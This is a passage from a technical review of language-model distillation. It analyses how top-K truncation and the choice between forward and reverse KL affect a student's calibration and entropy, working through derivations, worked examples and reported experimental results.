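The derivative for a dropped token is always positive, so training keeps lowering that token's probability towards zero. For a kept token, the derivative is zero when $p_i=t_i/M$. Suppose a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.2 over thousands of others. With $K=3$, the kept tokens' total probability $M$ is 0.8, and the student learns probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. If the teacher is calibrated, the first token is correct half the time at such positions, so the student is overconfident in it by 12.5 percentage points.

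The inflation factor $1/M$ depends on how uncertain the teacher is. If the teacher gives its top token a probability of 0.97 and the kept tokens total 0.99, the student learns 0.98 for the top token. If the top token has 0.10 and the kept tokens total only 0.40, the student learns 0.25. Truncation therefore barely changes the probabilities at easy positions but distorts them where the teacher's uncertainty was most informative.

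Rescaling the stored probabilities to sum to one does not help, since it makes 0.625 the explicit target. Leaving them unscaled does not help either. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) stores 100 tokens per position without rescaling and describes its loss as accounting exactly for the partial mass, but the loss has the truncated gradient above, so its optimum is still $t_i/M$. The paper's student, with about 3.2 billion parameters, had nearly the same training loss as one trained with the teacher running alongside, and each training step took 29% less time. The similar losses are not evidence that the two students are equally well calibrated.

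### Calibration in the Samsung experiments

Anshumann and colleagues pretrained 300-million-parameter LLaMA-style students with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. In next-token prediction, the student's confidence is the probability it assigns to its most likely token, and the prediction is correct if that token comes next in the text.

| Training target for the 300M student | ECE (%) |
|---|---|
| Teacher's full distribution | 0.7 |
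| The text alone, without a teacher | 1.2 |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.2 |
| Top 12 tokens | 4.7 |
| Top 3 tokens | 10.6 |

Full distillation slightly improved calibration over ordinary training. All three truncated students were worse calibrated than the student trained without a teacher, and their calibration error shrank as $K$ grew, as the derivation predicts.

The problem also occurred with a larger student. With a 3-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the ECE was 4.7% at $K=12$ and 0.2% with full distributions. This would be expected if the target is biased, because a more capable student fits the target more closely.

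These percentages measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it answers questions. If 30% of the sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is" went on to name Sydney, a model that gave Sydney a probability of 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated to the text. Most tokens also have nothing to do with facts, so an average over all of them can hide bad calibration at the few that decide an answer. ECE also doesn't measure discrimination. These are base models, and instruction tuning or other later training can change their probabilities again.

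### Repairs and their costs

The repairs differ in how they handle the missing 0.2. The table shows the probabilities that each repair would train the student toward in the three-token example, averaged over many similar positions. It assumes that the text follows the teacher's probabilities.

| Method | First token | Second | Third | All others together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
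| Top 3 only | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Even spread | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2, split equally |
| Ghost token | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2, split left open |
| Remainder to the true token | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Random sampling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Spreading the leftover probability evenly over the dropped tokens needs no extra storage and corrects the targets for the kept tokens, but it wrongly teaches the student that all the dropped tokens are equally likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a plausible word just below the cutoff and a fragment of an unrelated language would each get a target of about 0.000006.

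A ghost token is one extra entry that stands for everything outside the kept set. The student's probability for it is whatever the student gives to all the dropped tokens together. With $P$ for the student's total probability on the kept set, the loss is

$$L_G = -\sum_{i\in S} t_i\log p_i - (1-M)\log(1-P)$$

For kept tokens the derivative is again $p_i-t_i$, as in full distillation. For a dropped token it is

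$$\frac{\partial L_G}{\partial z_i} = p_i\left(1-\frac{1-M}{1-P}\right)$$

The bracket is the same for every dropped token, so training pushes all of them down if the student's total probability outside the kept set is too high, and up if it is too low. The student learns from the teacher how much total probability to give the dropped tokens, but not how to divide it among them.

Liquid AI used an equivalent loss for its LFM2 models, which have between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes storing the 32 most likely tokens from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. One term of the loss matches the total probability of those tokens, and another matches their relative probabilities. At a distillation temperature of 1, the two terms add up to the ghost-token loss, apart from a constant. Splitting the loss lets the developers apply a higher temperature to the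 relative probabilities alone. They also train on the actual next token, which gives the student some information about the tokens that weren't stored.

Giving the remainder to the true token also adds little overhead, because the training text already shows which token that is. If the text continues with the second token in the example, the target becomes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If it continues with a dropped token, that token gets 0.2. But the true token is usually one of the kept tokens, so they receive most of the remainder too. On average, a kept token's target is $t_i+(1-M)t_i$, which gives 0.6 for the first token, only slightly closer to the teacher's 0.5 than 0.625 is. The main gain is that dropped tokens no longer have a target of zero everywhere.

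Adding an ordinary next-token loss has a similar effect. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping 128 tokens raised the student's loss on held-out text by 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) compared with full distillation. Mixing 70% truncated distillation with 30% ordinary training brought the loss to within 0.01 nats of full distillation. But in the three-token example, a student trained on the same mixture would learn a probability of 0.5875 for the first token, which leaves 70% of the overconfidence. Held-out loss improves so much partly because it heavily penalises probabilities near zero, which the ordinary loss prevents. With 128 tokens, the kept tokens usually hold nearly all the probability, so the remaining overconfidence should be much smaller than in the example.

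As a fix, Anshumann and colleagues propose choosing the stored tokens by random sampling. For each position, they draw $n$ tokens from the teacher's distribution, allowing repeats, and use each token's share of the draws as its target. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5, it might come up six times in ten draws at one position and get a target of 0.6, then come up four times at a similar position and get 0.4, but its target is 0.5 on average. Since the full gradient is $p_i-t_i$, replacing $t_i$ with an estimate that is right on average leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

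Rare tokens also get the correct weight. With 50 draws per position, a token with probability 0.001 appears at about one position in 20. Where it appears once, its target is 1/50, or 0.02. Its average target over all positions is 0.001.

Random sampling makes the stored targets noisy. With 50 draws, the target for a token of probability 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.07 at each position. More draws reduce the noise but take more storage. The developer also needs the teacher's complete distribution to draw the samples, so the method doesn't work with interfaces that return only the top few tokens. In the Samsung experiments, random sampling performed about as well as full distillation and added less than 10% overhead to ordinary training.

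*Gemma 3 Technical Report* appears to give sampled tokens their rescaled teacher probabilities as targets, rather than their share of the draws. This would make the targets for unlikely tokens too low on average. With 256 draws, a token of probability 0.0001 would be sampled at about 2.5% of positions, and its target there would be only about 0.0001, so its average target would be about 40 times too low. The most likely tokens would gain the probability that unlikely tokens lose, though with 256 draws the total should be small at most positions.

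Combining the two approaches can reduce the noise. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) keeps the exact probabilities of the top tokens and samples only from the rest. In the example, the three most likely tokens would keep 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and one token drawn from the rest in proportion to the teacher's probabilities would get the remaining 0.2. The resulting probabilities are also correct on average. The paper uses this method to train tools for reading a model's hidden states and does not test it for pretraining students. An alternative that removed duplicate draws and corrected for each token's chance of selection caused unstable spikes in the gradient.

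A developer who owns the teacher can also store the final hidden state, the vector from which the network computes its logits, and reconstruct the full distribution during training. For Qwen3-8B this takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for all the logits. In Khanbayov and Kurban's test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, perplexity on held-out text (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) was 11.66 with stored hidden states, 11.65 with the teacher running alongside and 12.15 with only the top 256 tokens stored. Hidden states still take over a hundred times the 72 bytes needed for a dozen tokens, and storing them for a trillion positions would take about 8 petabytes.

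### Rescaling the student's probabilities as well

Some pipelines rescale both models' probabilities over the kept set before comparing them. This creates a different fault, which Khanbayov and Kurban analyse. The loss depends only on the ratios between the kept tokens' probabilities, so it does not correct errors in their total. In the three-token example, a student giving 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has zero loss, but so does one giving 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, and 0.6 to all other tokens combined.

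To see how the total would change, they distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B with 256 kept tokens and no ordinary next-token loss. The teacher assigned 2.2% of its probability to tokens outside the kept set. After 500 steps, the truncated student assigned them 7.8%, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on full distributions, and it was still moving away from the teacher. With the ordinary loss added, the truncated student assigned them 5.4% and the full-distribution student 4.7%. The student was already pretrained, and the researchers measured probability outside the kept set, not ECE. Still, the effect was the opposite of that in the Samsung experiments, where truncation removed too much probability from tokens outside the kept set. Top-K distillation can therefore make a student too confident or too diffuse, depending on whether the loss includes the student's probabilities for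 the whole vocabulary.

Truncation can slightly improve a student's text prediction. With two Qwen3 teachers, students trained on the top 1,024 tokens had slightly lower perplexity than students trained on full distributions, for example 18.3 against 18.6. How closely a student matched its teacher depended more on the choice of the two models than on $K$, the number of tokens kept. Post-training often uses reverse KL on the student's own text, where truncation needs different corrections, such as the one in *MOPD* (2026).

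### Calibrated to the data or to the teacher

Busbridge and colleagues compared students trained on the teacher's full distribution with students trained only on its most likely token. Training on only the top token is truncation with $K=1$ and the target probability set to 1, whatever the teacher's confidence. The students had 198 million parameters. The teachers came in seven sizes, all well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.4% and 0.6%.

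"Calibrated" can mean two things for such a student. Its confidence can match how often its prediction agrees with the text, or how often it agrees with the teacher's top choice. Suppose the teacher gives "river" a probability of 0.5 and every other word less, and the student copies this exactly. The text continues with "river" half the time across many such positions, so the student is calibrated to the text. But the teacher's top choice is "river" every time, so the student's 0.5 looks far too low when measured against that choice.

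The results follow this pattern.

| Student trained on | Measured against the text | Measured against the teacher's top token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's full distribution | calibrated | underconfident |
| Teacher's top token | overconfident | calibrated |

More training made the mismatches larger. When Busbridge and colleagues raised the training data from about 4 billion tokens to at least 128 billion, students trained on the teacher's full distribution became better calibrated to the text. Students trained only on the teacher's top token became worse calibrated to the text, even though they predicted the teacher's top choice better and their confidence in those predictions became more accurate. Larger teachers reduced the top-token students' overconfidence about the text but did not eliminate it.

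The full-distribution students were well calibrated even though they were often far smaller than their teachers. The ShuffleNetV1 image student became overconfident because it kept its teacher's confidence but lost nearly seven points of accuracy. A small language student need not become overconfident. Suppose it cannot distinguish two equally common contexts, and the teacher gives "river" a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. Forward KL is lowest when the student gives 0.6 in both. If the teacher is calibrated, "river" is the next word 60% of the time across the two contexts, so the student is still calibrated, although it has lost discrimination by giving both contexts the same probability.

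This averaging works only if the teacher's probabilities are accurate on the text used for distillation. Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students on different parts of the dataset, and most of the models saw no text twice. But the image teachers had often nearly memorised the pictures their students trained on, and gave probabilities close to 1 on them. This probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results.

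Averaging is also consistent with their results on a version of ECE that compares the student's confidence with the teacher's instead of with accuracy. Students of larger teachers were less confident than the teacher at positions where the student was unsure, and the mismatch was largest where the teacher was most confident. If a teacher gives "river" 0.9 in one context and "money" 0.9 in another, a student that can't tell the contexts apart can't give either word much more than 0.5.

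Busbridge and colleagues tried distillation temperatures from 0.5 to 10 and got the lowest student loss at 1, which leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged, for every model size. An image classifier's probabilities usually need softening before they contain much information about the alternatives, but text often has several reasonable continuations, so a language model teacher's distribution is already spread out at a temperature of 1. Changing the temperature would give the student the wrong frequencies to learn.

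## Forward and reverse KL in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen student

Distillation during pretraining normally uses forward KL. A developer who distills later, with the teacher running alongside the student, can just as easily use reverse KL, and on-policy recipes usually do. Zucchet and Linderman worked out how this choice changes the student's entropy, but they did not measure calibration. They started with algebra and small simulations, then distilled larger Qwen3 models into Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

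### Why forward KL leaves a student less certain than its teacher

In each context $i$ (the text before a given position), the student gives a token with logit $z_v$ the probability $p_S(v)=e^{z_v}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials. The negative log-probability of a token is therefore $\log Z - z_v$. Its average under the student's own probabilities is the student's entropy, and its average under the teacher's probabilities is the cross-entropy, which is the training loss:

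$$H(p_S)=\log Z-\sum_v p_S(v)\,z_v, \qquad C(p_T,p_S)=\log Z-\sum_v p_T(v)\,z_v$$

Now multiply all the student's logits by $1+\varepsilon$, which makes its distributions slightly sharper if $\varepsilon$ is positive. At $\varepsilon=0$ the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{d\varepsilon}=\sum_v p_S(v)\,z_v-\sum_v p_T(v)\,z_v = C(p_T,p_S)-H(p_S)$$

Training can make this change by scaling the weights of the network's last layer. At a stationary point, no small change to the weights alters the average loss to first order, so the right-hand side must average zero over all contexts. The student's average entropy then equals its average loss. Since cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus forward KL,

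$$\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[H(p_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[H(p_T)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)\bigr]$$

KL is never negative, so the student's average entropy is at least as high as the teacher's. The difference equals the KL that remains after training, so a student that cannot copy its teacher ends up more uncertain than the teacher.

The identity amounts to saying that temperature scaling on the training data would leave the student as it is.

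The identity requires a softmax output whose last layer the optimiser can rescale, as in ordinary language models, and training that has reached a stationary point. It covers only the contexts used in training. The student need not be close to its teacher, and it does not matter which model wrote the text, provided the text stays fixed. Because the identity describes only an average, the student can still be more certain than the teacher in some contexts, unless the network is flexible enough to rescale its logits in one context without affecting the others.

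Zucchet and Linderman tested the identity on models trained on ordinary text. The entropy of the process that produced the text is unknown, but a model's entropy should still equal its loss. The two matched closely for the OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, and for eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2's entropy and loss no longer matched on the pretraining data, as expected, but they did match on the fine-tuning data.

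Fine-tuning also lowered the OLMo models' entropy, even though it minimises forward KL. Fine-tuning text is more predictable than web text, so the models were imitating a lower-entropy source. Forward KL keeps a student's entropy above the teacher's, but that entropy can still fall far below its starting value.

### When reverse KL lowers entropy and when it raises it

Reverse KL can be split into two parts:

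$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)=-\sum_v p_S(v)\log p_T(v)\;-\;H(p_S)$$

The sum is smallest when the student puts all its probability on the teacher's most likely token. Subtracting $H(p_S)$ lowers the reverse KL more when the student spreads its probability out. If the student can represent any distribution, these two effects balance exactly at the teacher's distribution. If it cannot, the student may end up either more concentrated or more spread out than the teacher.

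Rescaling the logits gives no equally neat result here. Zucchet and Linderman derive only

$$H(p_S)=H(p_T)+\Delta-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)$$

where $\Delta$ is the average negative log-probability, under the teacher, of tokens drawn from the student, minus the same average for tokens drawn from the teacher. The student is less certain than the teacher in a context when $\Delta$ exceeds the remaining divergence, and more certain when it does not.

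A small example shows both outcomes. Suppose a student cannot tell two equally common contexts apart and must use one distribution for both. The teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 in one context, and 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495 in the other. Each teacher distribution has an entropy of 0.74 nats.

Average forward KL is lowest at the arithmetic mean of the distributions (0.495, 0.2525, 0.2525), which has an entropy of 1.04 nats. As the identity requires, this equals the distributions' average entropy, 0.74 nats, plus their average forward KL to the mean, 0.30 nats.

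Reverse KL is lowest when the student matches the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities in the two contexts, rescaled to sum to one. This mean is small for any token that is very unlikely in even one context. For the second token it is $\sqrt{0.495\times0.01}$, or about 0.07. After rescaling, the student gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.779, 0.111 and 0.111, with an entropy of 0.68 nats. It is more certain than the teacher was in either context, although it has less information about which context it is in.

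Other pairs of distributions give different results. The table shows entropies in nats.

| Teacher in one context | Teacher in the other | Teacher's entropy | Forward-KL student | Reverse-KL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.495, 0.01, 0.495 | 0.742 | 1.043 | 0.682 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.112 | 0.742 | 0.853 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 | 1.081 | 1.089 | 1.088 |

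With the 0.98 pair, the teacher is confident of a different token in each context. No token is likely in both, so the geometric mean is spread out and the reverse-KL student becomes even less certain than the forward-KL student. With the last pair, the teacher is so uncertain that the arithmetic and geometric means are almost the same, and both divergences raise entropy slightly.

When a student trained with reverse KL must share one distribution between conflicting contexts, it favours tokens that are reasonably likely in all of them rather than picking one context at random. Textbooks usually illustrate reverse KL by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Reverse KL settles on one peak, while forward KL covers both and the empty space between them. This example is misleading for language models because a softmax can represent several peaks at once.

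Zucchet and Linderman simulated a larger version of the problem, in which one weight matrix turns a fixed random vector for each context into logits for 64 tokens. With few contexts, the student could match its teacher and the choice of divergence made no difference. With more contexts, forward KL always raised entropy above the teacher's. Reverse KL lowered entropy below the teacher's until there were too many contexts or the teacher's distributions were too spread out, at which point entropy jumped above the teacher's. Divergences that interpolate between the two directions changed entropy gradually early in training but abruptly at convergence. In the experiments with real language models, reverse KL never raised average entropy.

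Weighting the two parts of reverse KL separately could also control the student's certainty. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) weights the teacher part by $\lambda$ and the entropy part by $1-\lambda$. The best student distribution is then proportional to $p_T(v)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha=\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. Equal weights reproduce the teacher's distribution, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a sharper one.

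They set $\lambda=1-H(p_T)/\log|V|$ at each position, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, so that the student imitates the teacher less strongly where the teacher is unsure. This makes $\alpha$ equal to $\log|V|/H(p_T)-1$. Qwen3's vocabulary has roughly 152,000 tokens, so the target is flatter than the teacher's distribution only if the teacher's entropy is above about 6 nats, the entropy of an even choice among 390 tokens. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the target gives them 0.999 and 0.001.

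A Qwen3-0.6B student trained this way averaged 29.6 for overlap with reference responses, compared with 28.4 for ordinary reverse KL. Li and colleagues also found that students' entropies generally matched their teachers' better. The students presumably stopped far short of the theoretical optimum, which would have removed nearly all their uncertainty.

### The divergence or the source of the text

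Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3-0.6B-Base with forward and reverse KL, on the student's own text and on the teacher's, to find out whether on-policy students have low entropy because of reverse KL or because of the text they train on. The teachers were the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with their step-by-step thinking mode switched off. Each of the twelve runs had 800 steps of 32 mathematics problems and computed the divergence over the full vocabulary at every position. They then measured the student's entropy on MATH500, a standard set of competition-style problems.

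Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both sources of text. Training on the student's own text gave higher entropy than training on the teacher's, although on-policy training is usually associated with low entropy. The choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect as the source of text. The low entropy of on-policy students therefore comes from reverse KL.

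These measurements used each student's own text, so differences between the students' solutions could explain part of the change. Zucchet and Linderman repeated the measurements on a fixed set of solutions from the teacher. Each divergence had the same effects as before, and entropy was lowest for the student trained with reverse KL on the teacher's text.

The teacher's size hardly mattered. All three teachers had nearly the same entropy on their own solutions, and Alibaba had distilled all three from the same larger models, so the experiment provides little evidence about teachers with different training histories.

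Each combination ran only once, though the pattern repeated across all three teachers. The runs do not test the exact identity for forward KL, because that identity depends on training being free to adjust the overall scale of the logits. Low-precision arithmetic rounded away every update to the normalisation parameters, including those that help set that scale.

Another team's paper, *OPD Before RL* (2026), reports an effect in the same direction outside mathematics. It compares forward and reverse KL on student-written answers to science questions, with the same student, teacher and data. The forward-KL student had higher entropy at every checkpoint and better scores at most of them. However, the implementations also differed in which tokens they used. The forward-KL implementation computed the divergence over the most likely tokens, while the reverse-KL implementation estimated it from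 sampled tokens.

In the Qwen experiment, much of the apparent damage to accuracy from forward KL may have come from how the students generated text rather than from what they had learned. When the students generated solutions at a temperature of 1, reverse KL slightly improved accuracy over the untrained student and forward KL reduced it, especially on the student's own text. But a student with higher entropy picks unlikely tokens more often, and one bad token can ruin a long solution. At a temperature of 0.6, all twelve students beat the original model's 42.9%, scoring between 43.0% and 46.3%.

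Reverse KL can push entropy much lower when the teacher has seen the solution. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that this happens because the student learns to imitate certainty it has no grounds for.

### Which positions lose their uncertainty

Average entropy doesn't show where in the text entropy has fallen. A drop in the student's entropy over where to place commas is less concerning than a drop over which method to use to solve a problem.

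Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base with reverse KL on the student's own text. They then measured each model's entropy at every token as it solved problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Entropy was at least 1 nat, about as uncertain as an even choice among three tokens, at 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's. Between 0.1 and 1 nat, the two models had similar entropy distributions. The student therefore mainly had fewer highly uncertain positions, where several continuations are plausible. Each model wrote its own solutions, so differences in the text may explain some of the gap.

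One reason may be that near-ties between tokens make the training signal noisy. In a simulation with 80 tokens and no context, Jin and colleagues updated a student from single sampled tokens, as many on-policy methods do, and let it sample only from its ten most likely tokens. The student's top token changed about 7 times during training when the teacher had low entropy, compared with about 84 times when the teacher had high entropy. In the high-entropy case, the set of ten candidates also kept changing, and the student did not converge to the teacher's distribution.

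To fix this, they added forward KL where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8, roughly 15–20% of tokens. This brought the student's share of high-entropy tokens much closer to the teacher's. The table compares methods for the 1.7-billion-parameter student on MATH500. Accuracy is averaged over eight attempts at each problem, and the last column shows the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

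| Training on the student's own text | Average accuracy (%) | Solved in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.8 | 84.8 |
| Forward KL | 67.2 | 85.0 |
| Reverse KL with a bonus for high entropy | 66.9 | 86.0 |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL at random positions | 67.3 | 84.8 |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL everywhere | 67.6 | 86.2 |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL where the teacher is unsure | 68.7 | 87.6 |

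The entropy bonus kept the student's average entropy about as high as the selective method did, but the student matched the teacher less closely at uncertain positions and was less accurate. Restoring average entropy was therefore not enough without uncertainty at the right positions. The differences are small, though, and some of the reported gains on AIME, which has 30 problems a year, amount to one extra problem.

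The remedy also has the truncation bias of the Samsung experiments. Jin and colleagues compute forward KL against the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. They apply it where the teacher is very uncertain, which is where truncation distorts the target most.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) correlates the student's entropy with the teacher's across the tokens of a solution the student has written. In one example, the correlation rose from 0.85 before distillation to 0.99 afterwards. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and its teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning.

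This could be consistent with the loss of uncertain positions in Jin and colleagues' student, even though both teams used reverse KL, because correlation doesn't measure the overall level of entropy. If a student had exactly half its teacher's entropy at every token, the correlation would be 1. The two pairs of models also differed in how hard the teacher was to copy. A student with the same architecture and almost the same weights as its teacher can nearly match it, so the direction of the divergence has little effect.

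Yang and colleagues also tested whether the entropy pattern matters for accuracy. At each position, they adjusted the temperature of one model's logits until its entropy matched that of another model. This changes how spread out the token probabilities are but keeps their ranking. In one run, the teacher was a copy of the student with its entropy matched to that of the model trained by reinforcement learning. An unaltered copy would have provided no training signal, but the adjusted copy raised the student's average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.2 points in 100 steps. The real teacher raised it by 4.8 points.

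The average entropy gap between student and teacher did not separate successful runs from unsuccessful ones. In one successful run with Qwen3-1.7B, the gap ended slightly larger than it began. All the students had under 2 billion parameters, and all the tasks were mathematical.

Even when a student closely matches its teacher's pattern, its entropy may not indicate where it is wrong. Yang and colleagues trained the same student separately on 7,000 problems that its teacher had answered correctly and 7,000 that the teacher had answered wrongly. Benchmark accuracy rose from 25.5% to 29.9% with the correctly answered problems and to 31.6% with the wrongly answered ones. The training did not compare the student's uncertainty with the right answer.

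### From lower entropy to overconfidence

Lower entropy makes a student overconfident only if its accuracy does not rise to match. In the three-token example, accuracy does not rise at all. If the teacher is calibrated, the first token is correct 49.5% of the time, and both students choose it. The forward-KL student assigns it a probability of 0.495 and is perfectly calibrated, while the reverse-KL student assigns it 0.779 and is overconfident by 28 percentage points.

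A model is overconfident if its average entropy on text is lower than its average loss, and checking this requires no bins. The forward-KL student's entropy and loss are both 1.04 nats. The reverse-KL student has an entropy of 0.68 nats but a loss of 1.24, so it is strongly overconfident. Zucchet and Linderman made this comparison for the OLMo 2 and Pythia models but not for their distilled Qwen students, so the calibration of those students remains unknown.

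Reverse KL could also damage discrimination. Suppose that elsewhere in the text the teacher always gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student copies them exactly. Its top token there is right 70% of the time, at a confidence of 0.70. But the student has a higher confidence, 0.779, in the earlier token, which is right only 49.5% of the time. With forward KL, it would be more confident in the token that is right more often.

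Temperature scaling cannot correct both positions. A temperature of about 2.9 lowers the 0.779 at one position to 0.495, but it also lowers the 0.70 at the other to 0.46. The overconfidence depends on how much the teacher's distributions conflict in the contexts that the student confuses, and a single temperature does not vary with that conflict.

The best-known measurement of calibration gave the opposite result. In *MiniLLM*, which helped popularise reverse KL for language models, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued that a small student trained with forward KL spreads probability over text its teacher would hardly ever produce. They distilled a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model into a 7-billion-parameter one using 12,500 instructions with human-written responses. They tested calibration on SST2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, using the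 probabilities of the label words as confidence.

| Model | SST2 ECE | SST2 accuracy (%) | BoolQ ECE | BoolQ accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.025 | 93.0 | 0.356 | 74.5 |
| Forward KL on the teacher's probabilities | 0.191 | 84.7 | 0.682 | 63.5 |
| Training on the teacher's text | 0.243 | 66.5 | 0.681 | 62.8 |
| MiniLLM, with reverse KL | 0.099 | 89.7 | 0.502 | 67.8 |

All three students were worse calibrated than the teacher, and the reverse-KL student came closest on both tasks. But it was also the most accurate student, and higher accuracy lowers ECE for any overconfident model. Besides its divergence, MiniLLM also differs from the other methods in training largely on the student's own text, accounting for how each token affects later ones, and adding ordinary pretraining text to the loss.

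The BoolQ figures are also hard to interpret. A model that is right 63.5% of the time and always completely certain has an ECE of 0.365. If it were underconfident on every answer, its ECE could not exceed 0.635. An ECE of 0.682 is possible only if the model tends to be confident when it is wrong and unconfident when it is right. The calculation may instead have summed the errors for the two labels, in which case the usual figure would be about half as large. The ranking of the students might not change after this correction, but the figures should not be compared with ECE from other experiments.

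On SST2, the forward-KL student's ECE is 0.191, but overconfidence alone could produce at most 0.153 at its accuracy. Some of its calibration error must therefore come from underconfidence, which fits forward KL's tendency to spread probability out. If that tendency is the cause, MiniLLM's lower ECE is consistent with the finding that reverse KL makes students more certain, because a sharper student can be better calibrated than one that is too diffuse for the task.

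*Distilling What Matters* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for GPT-2 students, tested on held-out examples from Dolly, the instruction dataset that Gu and colleagues used for training. The forward-KL student had an average confidence of 0.67 and an ECE of 0.22, while the reverse-KL student had an average confidence of 0.77 and an ECE of 0.31.

If the students are overconfident throughout, their accuracy is confidence minus ECE, or 0.45 with forward KL and 0.46 with reverse KL. Reverse KL would then have raised confidence by ten points and accuracy by one, much as in the three-token example. The paper, however, calls the forward-KL student underconfident. That would put its accuracy at about 0.89, nearly twice the reverse-KL student's, which is implausible, especially since forward KL gave the lowest-quality responses of the divergences tested.

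*Distilling What Matters* warns against using these figures to rank methods. The dataset contains only one of the many good responses to each instruction, and ECE rose with average confidence across all six training settings. The figures therefore measure calibration to the text, as in the pretraining experiments.

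## Training on one sampled answer per question

The Qwen students in the last section received their teachers' probabilities at every position. A student trained only on the teacher's text has to learn the teacher's uncertainty from differences between sampled answers. If it sees only one answer per question and memorises it, the student can become certain where its teacher was not.

### Sequence-level distillation

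Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced training on a teacher's text for machine translation. Their ideal loss treats each complete answer $y$ to a question $x$ as one option among all possible answers:

$$L_{\mathrm{seq}} = -\sum_{y} p_T(y\mid x)\,\log p_S(y\mid x)$$

This sum has too many terms to compute, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. The developer therefore samples one teacher answer $y^*$ and minimises $-\log p_S(y^*\mid x)$, which is ordinary next-token training on that text.

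Kim and Rush chose $y^*$ by beam search rather than drawing it at random. Beam search extends several partial translations in parallel and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which approximates the teacher's most likely translation. The table shows results for an English–German student with 84 million parameters. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and the second column gives the probability of the translation the student produces by taking its most likely word at each step.

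| Student trained on | Probability of its own translation | Perplexity on human translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 0.9% | 8.2 | 14.7 |
| The same, plus the teacher's word probabilities | 1.0% | 8.0 | 15.4 |
| The teacher's best translations | 16.9% | 22.7 | 18.9 |

The teacher, with 221 million parameters, gave its own translation a probability of only 1.3%. The student trained on the teacher's best translations had a far more concentrated probability distribution than the teacher and was much worse at predicting what human translators wrote, but it translated better than the other two students. Kim and Rush considered this concentration useful because a small model doesn't need to use its capacity on translations it will never produce.

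### Spread within one student and between students

Developers now usually sample the teacher's answers at random. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) separates two kinds of variance that can result: how much one student's answers to the same question differ (within-student variance) and how much separately trained students differ from each other (between-student variance). If every student copied the teacher perfectly, each would have the same variance as the teacher, and there would be no variance between students.

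Suppose a teacher answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A developer trains many students, each on one answer sampled from the teacher, and every student memorises its answer. About 60% of the students then always answer A and the rest always answer B. Together they reproduce the teacher's split, but no single student has any uncertainty. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the teacher's answers have a variance of 0.24. A perfect copy of the teacher would have the same variance in its own answers, whereas the memorising students have this variance only between one student and another.

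Cui and Pei looked for this effect on biomedical questions from the BioASQ benchmark, with GPT-2 as the teacher and the smaller DistilGPT2 as the student. Because the answers are free text, they converted each one to a vector with Sentence-BERT, which gives sentences of similar meaning nearby vectors, and measured how spread out the vectors were.

In the first design, ten students started from the same weights, and the temperature used to sample the teacher's answers varied. Higher temperatures made the students slightly less like the teacher but hardly changed the variance between students. The spread within each model was measured by drawing 1,000 answers and projecting their vectors onto a single axis. The student's distribution was clearly narrower than the teacher's.

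The second design used 20 students trained from the same starting weights on the same teacher answers, with 20 answers drawn from each model. The students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, though Cui and Pei call the difference negligible.

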